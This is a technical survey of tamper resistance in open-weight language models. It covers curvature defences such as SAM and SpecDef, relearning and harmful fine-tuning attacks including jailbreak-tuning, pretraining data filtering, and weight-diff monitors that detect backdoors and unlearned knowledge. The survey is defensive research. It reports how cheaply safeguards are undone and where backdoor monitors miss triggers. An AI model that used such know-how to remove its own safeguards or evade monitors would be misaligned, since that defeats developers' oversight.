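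| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | 510 (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 510 (49.9%) | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.5 | 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
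| TAR | 29.0 | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

The table lists the original model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though an appendix names Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 48.2%, so passing 60% required some new learning as well as recovery.

At the lowest rate, most of the unlearned models seemed robust. At every higher rate, nearly all of them passed 60% within about a hundred steps. The figure of 223 for gradient difference has a standard deviation of 248, which suggests that one of its three runs reached the cap and the other two finished quickly. An evaluation that used only the lowest rate would have greatly overstated the robustness of almost every method.

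SAM made little difference to NPO. At the lowest rate, it left accuracy five points lower after 510 steps. At the higher rates, the differences in the number of steps were no larger than the variation between runs, and Rosati and colleagues measured accuracy only every ten steps. Their attack was much stronger than Fan and colleagues' because it used a thousand questions in the same format as the test, rather than at most 60 texts. SAM's advantage may be too small to show against such a strong attack.

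They then applied SpecDef with α = 10,000 to the ELM model. Within about ten steps, every run at every rate had diverged, which they define as a doubling of perplexity on Wikipedia text. They count this as a success for the defence because an attacker wants a working model. Accuracy on the biology questions was then about 17% to 20%, but this doesn't show that the knowledge has gone, because the model was broken.

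The three curvature-adapting optimisers tested did not overcome SpecDef, although α had to reach 100,000 before every run with Muon, the most effective of them, diverged. Image generators collapsed in a similar way. After SpecDef was applied at high settings, attempts to restore an erased Van Gogh style produced only black images.

### One ratio behind both strategies

In the quadratic picture, the number of steps an attacker needs grows with the ratio Λ/κ, where Λ is the largest curvature in any direction and κ is the curvature along the attack. Flattening lowers κ and sharpening raises Λ, so both slow relearning.

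A defence fails if it changes both curvatures together. If SAM lowers Λ by as much as κ, the attacker can fully compensate by taking larger steps. The relearning table is consistent with this, since the unlearned models resisted relearning only at low learning rates.

Rosati and colleagues looked for curvature effects in the earlier defences and found no unusually large singular values in the weights. Gradients were often larger than normal at first, but in runs where NPO, gradient difference or RepNoise (a defence that disrupts the model's representations of harmful text) resisted the attack, the gradients became very small and the loss stopped changing. They infer, without having measured the curvature itself, that these methods leave the model where the attacker's loss in particular is flat.

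They tested the idea by sharpening the defended models slightly, with α = 10 in 20 layers. The NPO model had withstood 510 steps before sharpening, but afterwards it passed 60% in 73. NPO with SAM lasted 70 steps and RMU lasted 23. The undefended model also learned faster, in 20 steps instead of 100, so mild sharpening may act much like a higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ had nearly the same effect as sharpening on NPO, with or without SAM.

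Optimisers that estimate curvature can also take larger steps where the loss is flat. At the lowest learning rate, one of them, AdaHessian, took the RMU model past 60% in 183 steps, which Adam had failed to do in 510 steps.

Too little sharpening can therefore be worse than none. After 2,597 steps of training on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, a model protected by RepNoise gave harmful answers to 10% of requests. With SpecDef added at α = 1,000, it gave them to 70% after 40 steps. The larger gradients sped up the attack without making any of the runs diverge.

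With enough sharpening, the two strategies can reinforce each other. At the lowest rate, α = 1,000 made every run diverge for the gradient-difference model but not for the ELM model, which had relearned faster. TAR also combined well with SpecDef. These results support the ratio, but they come from only a few models, and Rosati and colleagues did not try the combination with SAM.

### What curvature control can promise

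Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to undo its safeguards. But harmless fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its other abilities nearly intact, so the user may never notice. Strong sharpening would make this failure obvious. If the same training made the model produce nonsense within ten steps, the user would stop.

However, SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the legitimate uses that are a main reason for publishing weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope that later versions can slow training only on chosen data. Flattening leaves ordinary fine-tuning possible and adds some resistance to short or gentle training, which may be enough if the later data mention the forgotten subject only in passing.

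Sharpening also needs a wide safety margin. When Rosati and colleagues trained Llama on harmful answers, only a sharpening strength of α = 1,000,000 made every run diverge at every learning rate. At α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, some runs turned harmful while still working normally, and training took about 33 steps on average instead of 293. Weak sharpening could therefore make an accident more likely.

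The relearning tests on language models also did not cover learning rates below 10⁻⁶, because undefended models did not reach the target at those rates. A sharpened model might still learn there because its gradients are larger. In the Van Gogh experiment, α = 10,000 gave no protection at rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, and covering those rates as well took a multiplier of at least a million. Low-precision number formats would round away many such small updates, but an attacker can choose a more precise format.

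Curvature can at best delay a determined attacker. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training with an amount of work that grows only linearly with the size of the model. They conclude that slowing convergence cannot by itself secure a published model, though it may deter people with little skill or computing power. This deterrent weakens further once one capable attacker has done the work, because that person can share the repaired weights with everyone else.

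## How much further training do tamper-resistant safeguards withstand?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can protect them only before release. Anyone who downloads them can choose the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps, and can start again from the original file if an attempt fails. A safeguard that holds for 500 steps therefore gives little protection against someone willing to run 5,000. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer cannot solve this by lengthening the defence, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack afterwards.

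Short tests can miss this problem. In the earlier example of a flattened forget objective, the attacker needed about 187 steps, by which point the objective had risen by 2.5. After 50 steps it had risen by only 0.003, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that the model had hardly changed.

Results also depend on small details of the test. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues repeated the published evaluations of two defences, RepNoise and TAR. According to a summary by Zloczower and colleagues, a different random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule or dataset was enough to overturn the original conclusions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that, across the field, designers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that even the best last only several hundred.

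### Fifteen defences and four loss functions

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by how each is meant to stop an attacker. Twelve use anchoring, which is designed to keep the harmful loss (the prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply) high. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the harmful loss fall but is designed to make the model lose its general abilities at the same time.

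Nearly all the defences train on an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They modify it in four ways. In the table, L_h is the harmful loss, L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks, R is a penalty that varies between methods, and α, β and λ set the strength of each term. The counts add up to sixteen because one defence combines two of the modifications and is counted twice.

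| Template | Loss | Defences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over small δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | 6 | SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ) | 2 | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is θ after a simulated attack | 6 | TAR |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + a term linking L_h and L_c | 2 | SEAM |

A robust-basin defence trains the model to keep its safeguard under whichever small change to its weights or activations would weaken it most. SAM-unlearning, Fan and colleagues' sharpness-aware method, trained against changes much smaller than those made by a single step of real fine-tuning.

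RepNoise raises the model's loss on harmful text and pushes its activations on that text towards random noise, layer by layer. This is meant to leave little structure in the activations that later gradient updates could use.

TAR (tampering attack resistance) repeatedly runs a brief harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. It therefore trains resistance only at the points in weight space that these simulated attacks reach. Another loss term keeps the model's ordinary predictions and internal activations close to their old values.

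SEAM tries to set harmful and ordinary training against each other. Let g_h and g_c be the gradients of the harmful loss and the ordinary loss. SEAM minimises the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = g_h · g_c / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_c‖)

When the cosine between g_h and g_c is negative, each attacking step raises the ordinary loss by about −s(g_h · g_c), according to the first-order formula used earlier for backdoors.

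The cosine does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, which may limit the method. Suppose the cosine is −0.5, the harmful gradient has length 2 and the step size is 0.01. If the ordinary gradient has length 1, each step raises the ordinary loss by 0.01. If its length is 0.01, as it might be in a model that already does well on ordinary tasks, each step raises the loss by 0.0001. When the gradient is this small, the damage depends on the curvature of the ordinary loss, which determines how the gradient changes along the attacker's path.

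The boundaries between the templates are loose. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list the defence AntiDote under robust basins in their table but discuss it as a look-ahead method in their text. Their main point is that each defence, however it is classified, is designed for a limited attacker, and that nothing maintains the protection once the weights have moved beyond the region or the simulated attack it was trained on.

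### What happened in 72 attacks

To test this argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights. The defences were three robust-basin methods (Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning), two look-ahead methods (Booster and CTRAP) and one coupling method (SDD). They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. A judging model, StrongREJECT, rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to the person asking.

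In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had made almost no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The clear exception was Zephyr defended with VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples on which the model does worst. This model's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, it scored only 42.5% on general questions before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and its score fell to 37.8% at the highest learning rate. Because the judge rates usefulness, the low harmfulness may partly come from a generally weaker model.

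Capability fell in other runs too. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241, while the score on general questions fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. An attacker would gain little from such a model. CTRAP is designed to make a model collapse under harmful training, but on Zephyr capability fell by only about seven points while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. With Vaccine on Llama-2, the general score improved from 45.1% to 53.7% during the attack, as harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

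A model being more harmful than at release is only weak evidence that its defence failed, since this is true even of VAA on Zephyr. The size of the mean rise and the result on Llama-3.1 are stronger evidence. It is less clear that longer training causes the failures, because in most defended runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Many of these defences therefore seem to have delayed the attack very little.

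The experiment has other limits. Each run used one random seed, and the general questions were also used to choose the settings for most of the defences. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove biology knowledge, but here it had to preserve refusals. The six defences did not include an information-removal method, so the results don't cover RepNoise.

### When the attacker can also choose the method

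Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most harmful version of each model that lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This limit excluded models that looked very harmful but had lost most of their abilities.

Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.86 and 0.93, so greater size did not protect them.

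A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of prompt people use to get round refusals, was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Changing activations instead of weights did less damage to the larger models. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, as the evidence on refusals would suggest.

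The ranking of models gives developers little guidance. Among Qwen3 models, the versions with chat and safety training were usually less harmful after an attack than the base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average harmfulness across malicious attacks was 0.76 with this training and 0.84 without it. Among Llama 3 models the order was reversed, apparently because the chat versions gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

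Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. The 10% limit applied to each model's own starting score, so an attacker on TAR only had to preserve the capability that remained after the defence was added.

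Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on three models. TAR lowered the average score over malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four other defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. Better-tuned defences sometimes worked against a much weaker attack that used few steps and little harmful data. For example, Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the stronger attack, scores were 0.82 or more with all the same tuned defences. These defences may therefore help against accidents and low-effort attacks.

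Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) re-tested SEAM and TAR in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and found that both remained vulnerable. They attribute this to harmful knowledge that the safeguards leave in the model.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer can keep that knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered text. They flagged documents for removal using a list of terms linked to dangerous biology, and in one version a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents without visibly reducing the model's unrelated abilities.

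EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers about the subject that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. In a post about the paper, the researchers explain that "resisted" means scoring below the unfiltered model. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good training data.

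Ten thousand training steps are cheap to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it.

Their own experiments used models that learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing protein families. The filtered models regained almost all of the lost performance. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) at 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Filtering was therefore harder to reverse in larger models, but even the largest figure corresponds to only about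 $80 of computing time.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) directly compares filtering with unlearning, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It measures how much medical text each model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, one trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, and one trained with individual medical words and phrases hidden needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell almost at once.

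In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and, as a further safeguard, took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents at regular intervals during pretraining. The table lists their results for models with about one billion weights alongside those of the other studies. The token figure for proteins is estimated from the reported computation.

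| Study | Safeguard | Fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | Resisted about 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein filtering, 3 billion weights | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
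| Glarou and Jaggi | Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering with gradient ascent | 2.09 million tokens |

The studies' results differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because they measure different things, so the numbers are comparable only within a study. A hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a novel, is too little text to teach a model much medicine. A model that matches the unfiltered model's loss after that much training has probably adapted mainly to the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which require knowledge of facts.

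### Do later edits hide knowledge that filtering leaves absent?

The gap between filtering and unlearning fits the view that unlearning hides knowledge while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. But fine-tuning on the missing subject can't show whether this view is correct, because it teaches new material as well as recovering hidden knowledge.

Training on unrelated data is more informative. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biology, and the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise. Models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful text after pretraining, quickly regained the knowledge. The Wikipedia text can't have taught them most of it, since the filtered models trained on the same text without improving.

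Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was about 50%, but fine-tuning on the retained images alone raised it to nearly 100%. Classifiers trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50%.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared models that behaved alike but had been trained differently. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much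 faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

Relearning speed alone isn't conclusive evidence that knowledge remains, because it also depends on how the weights are scaled. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by trying several learning rates and using the one that restored the most knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts avoids the problem, because rescaling the weights can't add facts they don't contain. Overall, there is strong evidence that most unlearning leaves knowledge behind.

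The same copying procedure can also make unlearning last. When Lee and colleagues trained a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one, the fresh model relearned the removed material much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A version that needs less computation adds noise to the unlearned weights and then repairs the damage by copying. At its strongest setting, it matched perfect filtering while using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining takes.

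A lack of knowledge does not fully explain why some models resist further training. Filtering medical documents out of the pretraining data should already leave a model knowing little medicine, yet in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, adding gradient ascent during pretraining raised the amount of further training needed to recover medical performance about twentyfold. The ascent may have removed medical knowledge that got past the document filter, but token filtering, which also catches medical passages in other documents, raised that amount only about twofold. Part of the effect of gradient ascent may be specific to the loss on medical papers, because its advantage over token filtering on medical exam questions had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

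A high starting loss doesn't explain the resistance either. In one comparison on a small model, Glarou and Jaggi let pretraining and gradient ascent share the optimiser's running averages. This raised the medical loss by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed almost the same amount of text in total. They don't identify the cause of the slower learning, but suggest studying how the model organises medical and other knowledge internally.

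Not every addition to filtering helps. When O'Brien and colleagues taught their filtered models false information about the subject removed from the training data, the models often scored higher on questions about it.

Part of the gap between filtering and the other defences also reflects their different goals. A model that refuses usually still contains the answer, so an attacker only has to stop it refusing, whereas the attacker has to teach a filtered model the material. Hossain and colleagues left filtering out of their comparison for this reason, so neither their scores nor the 72 runs compare it directly with the other defences. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

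### Did anyone measure the curvature?

None of these studies measured the curvature of a loss. Zloczower and colleagues draw a defended model on a plateau of harmful loss, with a steep drop further along the attacker's path. They label the picture a schematic and do not claim that every anchoring method works this way. They also write that a defence moves a model into a flatter region, but this describes what the defence is meant to do.

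Siddiqui and colleagues came closest to locating a safeguard in weight space. They found that two properties predicted how well unlearning resisted reversal: the length of the weight difference between the original and unlearned models, and linear mode connectivity, which is whether the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They used these findings to design methods that resist relearning better. The findings agree with Min and colleagues' result that cleaned models stay vulnerable when their weights remain close to those of the backdoored original. But length has the same problem with scaling as relearning speed, and a low loss along one line is weak evidence about the curvature in other directions.

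It looks feasible to measure directly how sharp the loss is along the weight change δ made by a safeguard added after pretraining. With the models from before and after the safeguard was added, a researcher can calculate δ and then compute δᵀFδ twice, using the Fisher information matrix F for ordinary text and then for harmful requests. Repeating this at several points during an attack would show whether the parts of the safeguard that disappear first are sharp for the attacker's loss, as the decay formula predicts.

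This test doesn't apply to filtering, because the filtered and unfiltered models come from separate pretraining runs. The difference between their weights reflects both the missing documents and other divergence over hundreds of billions of tokens of training, so there is no single edit whose direction could be called flat or sharp.

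## Can an auditor find the edit by comparing two models?

To measure how sharp the loss is along an edit, a researcher needs the weights from before and after the edit. An auditor may have only the edited model's weights, or may only be able to send it prompts and read its answers. Auditors often have both sets of weights when someone has fine-tuned a public model, and this puts them in the best position.

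An auditor who has only the model's outputs must ask about the right subject, because a random sample of prompts can easily miss a rare change. If the auditor has only the edited weights, the edit is small compared with the weights themselves. In the small models that Khilar (2026) studied in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their length. Youssef and colleagues could read most ROME edits from the edited weights alone, but almost no null-space edits. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones removes everything the two models share.

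### Why a quiet edit still shows in the weights

Suppose an edit adds this matrix to one of a model's weight matrices:

ΔW = σuvᵀ

Here u and v are vectors of length 1 and σ is the size of the change. For an activation a, the matrix's output changes by σ(v·a)u. If v·a = 0 for every activation that ordinary text produces, the output on that text stays the same, however large σ is. *AlphaEdit* relies on this to protect retained knowledge.

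For example, suppose ordinary text produces the activation (1, 0), a trigger produces (0, 1), and ΔW has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). The edit changes the output by (0, 0) on ordinary text and by (3, 4) on the trigger. An auditor who subtracts the two models' weights and computes the singular value decomposition of the difference gets σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). The vector v is the pattern that activates the edit, and u is the direction that the edit writes, so the auditor finds both without any input that contains the trigger.

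Real edits have more than one component, but training tends to concentrate the change in a few of them. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that training repeatedly on one fixed input vector changes the matrix by exactly one component. A backdoor pairs the same trigger with similar responses in many examples, so its edit is likely to have a few strong components.

Null-space edits may also be easier to detect in practice than in theory. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit's edits change a layer's output on preserved knowledge, because the method uses an approximate null space. These changes grow as edits accumulate and are often larger than MEMIT's, so a long series of such edits may detectably change the model's outputs on ordinary text.

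### Flagging inputs that use the edit

Zhong and Raghunathan turn the weight difference into a monitor. They work with the two matrices in each layer that write into the model's running state, one from attention and one from the feed-forward block:

1. Subtract the original matrix from the edited one.
2. Keep the 20 left singular vectors (the u vectors) with the largest singular values.
3. Run normal conversations through the edited model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each vector.
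4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges.

Harmless conversations also sometimes set a new maximum or minimum, which causes a false alarm. After n − 1 conversations, the chance that the next one does so along a given vector is 2/n, so with t vectors the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. The monitor skips the last three layers, which makes t 1,160 for a 32-layer model, and with 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were lower, probably because the same unusual conversations are extreme along many vectors.

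The table shows how often the monitor had flagged a conversation by the end of the model's answer when the conversation contained a trigger or touched on an unlearned subject.

| Edited model | Flagged (%) | False alarms on normal conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, all weights trained, three trigger types | 93.3–100 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Backdoor, LoRA, four trigger types | 100 | 0.20–0.42 |
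| Backdoor, LoRA, several alternative triggers | 66.7 | 0.24 |
| Backdoor from poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 0.70 |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.0 | 1.79 |
| Hazardous knowledge unlearned with RMU | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| Circuit breaking | 95.4 | 0.90 |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak LoRA result to trigger words such as "2024", which also occur in normal conversations. When they trained a new model with rarer trigger words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain little of the final gap.

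The directions of the change matter more than its overall size. At a false alarm rate of about 2%, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning. At the same rate, measuring only the distance between the two models' activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, and a method that uses only outputs caught at most 32%.

Some of the unlearned knowledge is also still present in the model. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the RMU model's activations while it answered, and recovered 77% of its original performance on hazardous biology and 39% on cybersecurity.

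This monitor checks inputs, so it can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan read the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each vector. For the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter. For a commercial Qwen model, 26 vectors were related to emoji, and the model used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. This audit would also miss a backdoor if its trigger never occurs in the conversations.

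The monitor also needs the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the edited weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

An auditor can skip the conversations by translating the directions into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. They compared three kinds of model diffing:

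- The weight method takes the top four left singular vectors for each writing matrix.
- The activation method averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- The output method lists the tokens whose scores the edited model raises most often on 1,000 ordinary texts.

The weight and activation methods produce directions inside the model, and a "lens" converts each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest lens treats the direction as though it were at the last layer. The best one, the J++-lens, uses a matrix for each layer that estimates, mostly from ordinary text, what the remaining layers would do to the direction. For example, for a backdoor that makes the model mention whales after a code phrase, the weight method ranked a whale-related word 28th with the simplest lens and first with the J++-lens.

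Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors, one of them in two ways, which gave six models. They also trained a version of each that left no trace of the telling words on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the best rank of a telling word among 72,558 tokens, using the J++-lens for the weights. The control models were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but only with normal answers.

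| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, no trace | Weights, control | Outputs | Outputs, no trace | Outputs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile fixed reply | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 | 6,665 |
| Whales after a code phrase | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |
| Whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |
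| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |

The weight method ranked a word that revealed the edit among its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The output method also did so for the two whale backdoors and the fixed reply, but only while those edits left a trace. The first whale model never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but it had become slightly more likely to, which was enough for the output method to pick up. Once training had removed that trace, the whale word fell to rank 8,582 under the output method. The activation method failed in the same way, with the whale word falling from rank 2 to 368 and the hostile word from 105 to 25,543.

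The controls show that some apparent detections were false. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words typical of refusals. In the LoRA version, these words ranked second in the control, which had no backdoor. The weight method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which harmless safety training also causes. Excluding both LoRA settings for this reason leaves nine convincing detections out of ten. The output method did worse here, ranking a refusal word fifth in one control but 895th in the model with the backdoor.

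They also searched for triggers, using the matrices that read from the running state instead of those that write to it. The search ranked the trigger first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. But it also ranked the same words between first and third in the controls. A high rank therefore shows that the model saw the word during fine-tuning, but the auditor still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

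The comparison probably overstates how well the weight method would work in a real audit. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in every model. If they were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest components would mostly reflect the legitimate data. The scores also require a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor would not have. Each result comes from a single training run.

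### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method also looks for the trigger, without running the suspect model. It runs the original model to find the activation x that each vocabulary token produces at each early layer, then computes the length of ΔW·x, which measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token.

By itself this score is almost useless. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model and found a correlation of 0.78 between their scores, because much of the pattern comes from the original model. The method therefore needs several clean fine-tunes as a baseline. For each token it computes

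z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean comparisons) / standard deviation in clean comparisons

Suppose a common token scores 9 in the suspect model and normally scores 8.5, with a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is 0.5. A trigger token that scores 3 but normally scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a z-score of 10 and ranks far higher. In one test on three backdoors, the method recovered all three triggers with z-scoring and none without it. Five clean models and a separate reference are enough, and they don't need to have been trained on the same task as the suspect model.

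Khilar fixed this score before inventing the trigger phrases for the main test. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word or word piece was part of the trigger. Eight of these backdoors were in a model with 360 million weights, and six were in a GPT-2 model of similar size. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method would pick "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely completions.

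The training data also contained harmless phrases that resembled the trigger, so the method could not succeed by finding an unusual opening phrase alone. But each main word of a trigger also appeared in two of the harmless phrases, while words found only in harmless phrases appeared in one. Part of the result could therefore reflect word frequency in the training data, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls. In an earlier test, Khilar used a reference model also trained on the phrases. The method then found a trigger word in four of six models and returned a word from a harmless phrase in the other two.

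The traces don't show where the backdoor operates. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one model that had lost its backdoor, the trigger still ranked first, so the weights can retain traces of the training after the behaviour is gone.

The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor, but they are sensitive to how it was trained. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate were falsely flagged. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical length removed both false positives without losing any backdoor detections in that test.

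### Do these methods work on larger models?

Khilar tested the full method only on models with up to 0.5 billion weights, and other evidence suggests that size could be a problem. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied LoRA adapters, which people share as fine-tuned versions of a public model. An adapter is already a weight difference, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract one model from another. The adapters taught a model to spot malicious prompts, and 25 poisoned examples were enough to make it approve any prompt that began with a certain citation.

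Lelle's weight detector measures how unevenly the length of the change is spread across the matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1. On the seven-billion-weight version, the AUC fell to 0.65, close to chance. That figure is rough, with a standard error of about 0.14, because the test included only four clean adapters. At that size, an adapter's random starting values affected the measurement more than the poison did. The same statistic also failed on a Llama model with one billion weights, but the average length of the change separated the two groups perfectly.

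*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a detector that perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters when tested on new adapters from three model families. The detector is calibrated on a set of adapters for each family, and the most informative feature depends on the model, so an auditor would need a similar set for every new model.

A large US government programme reached a similar conclusion, reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Weight analysis worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available, and was much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger by running the model took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

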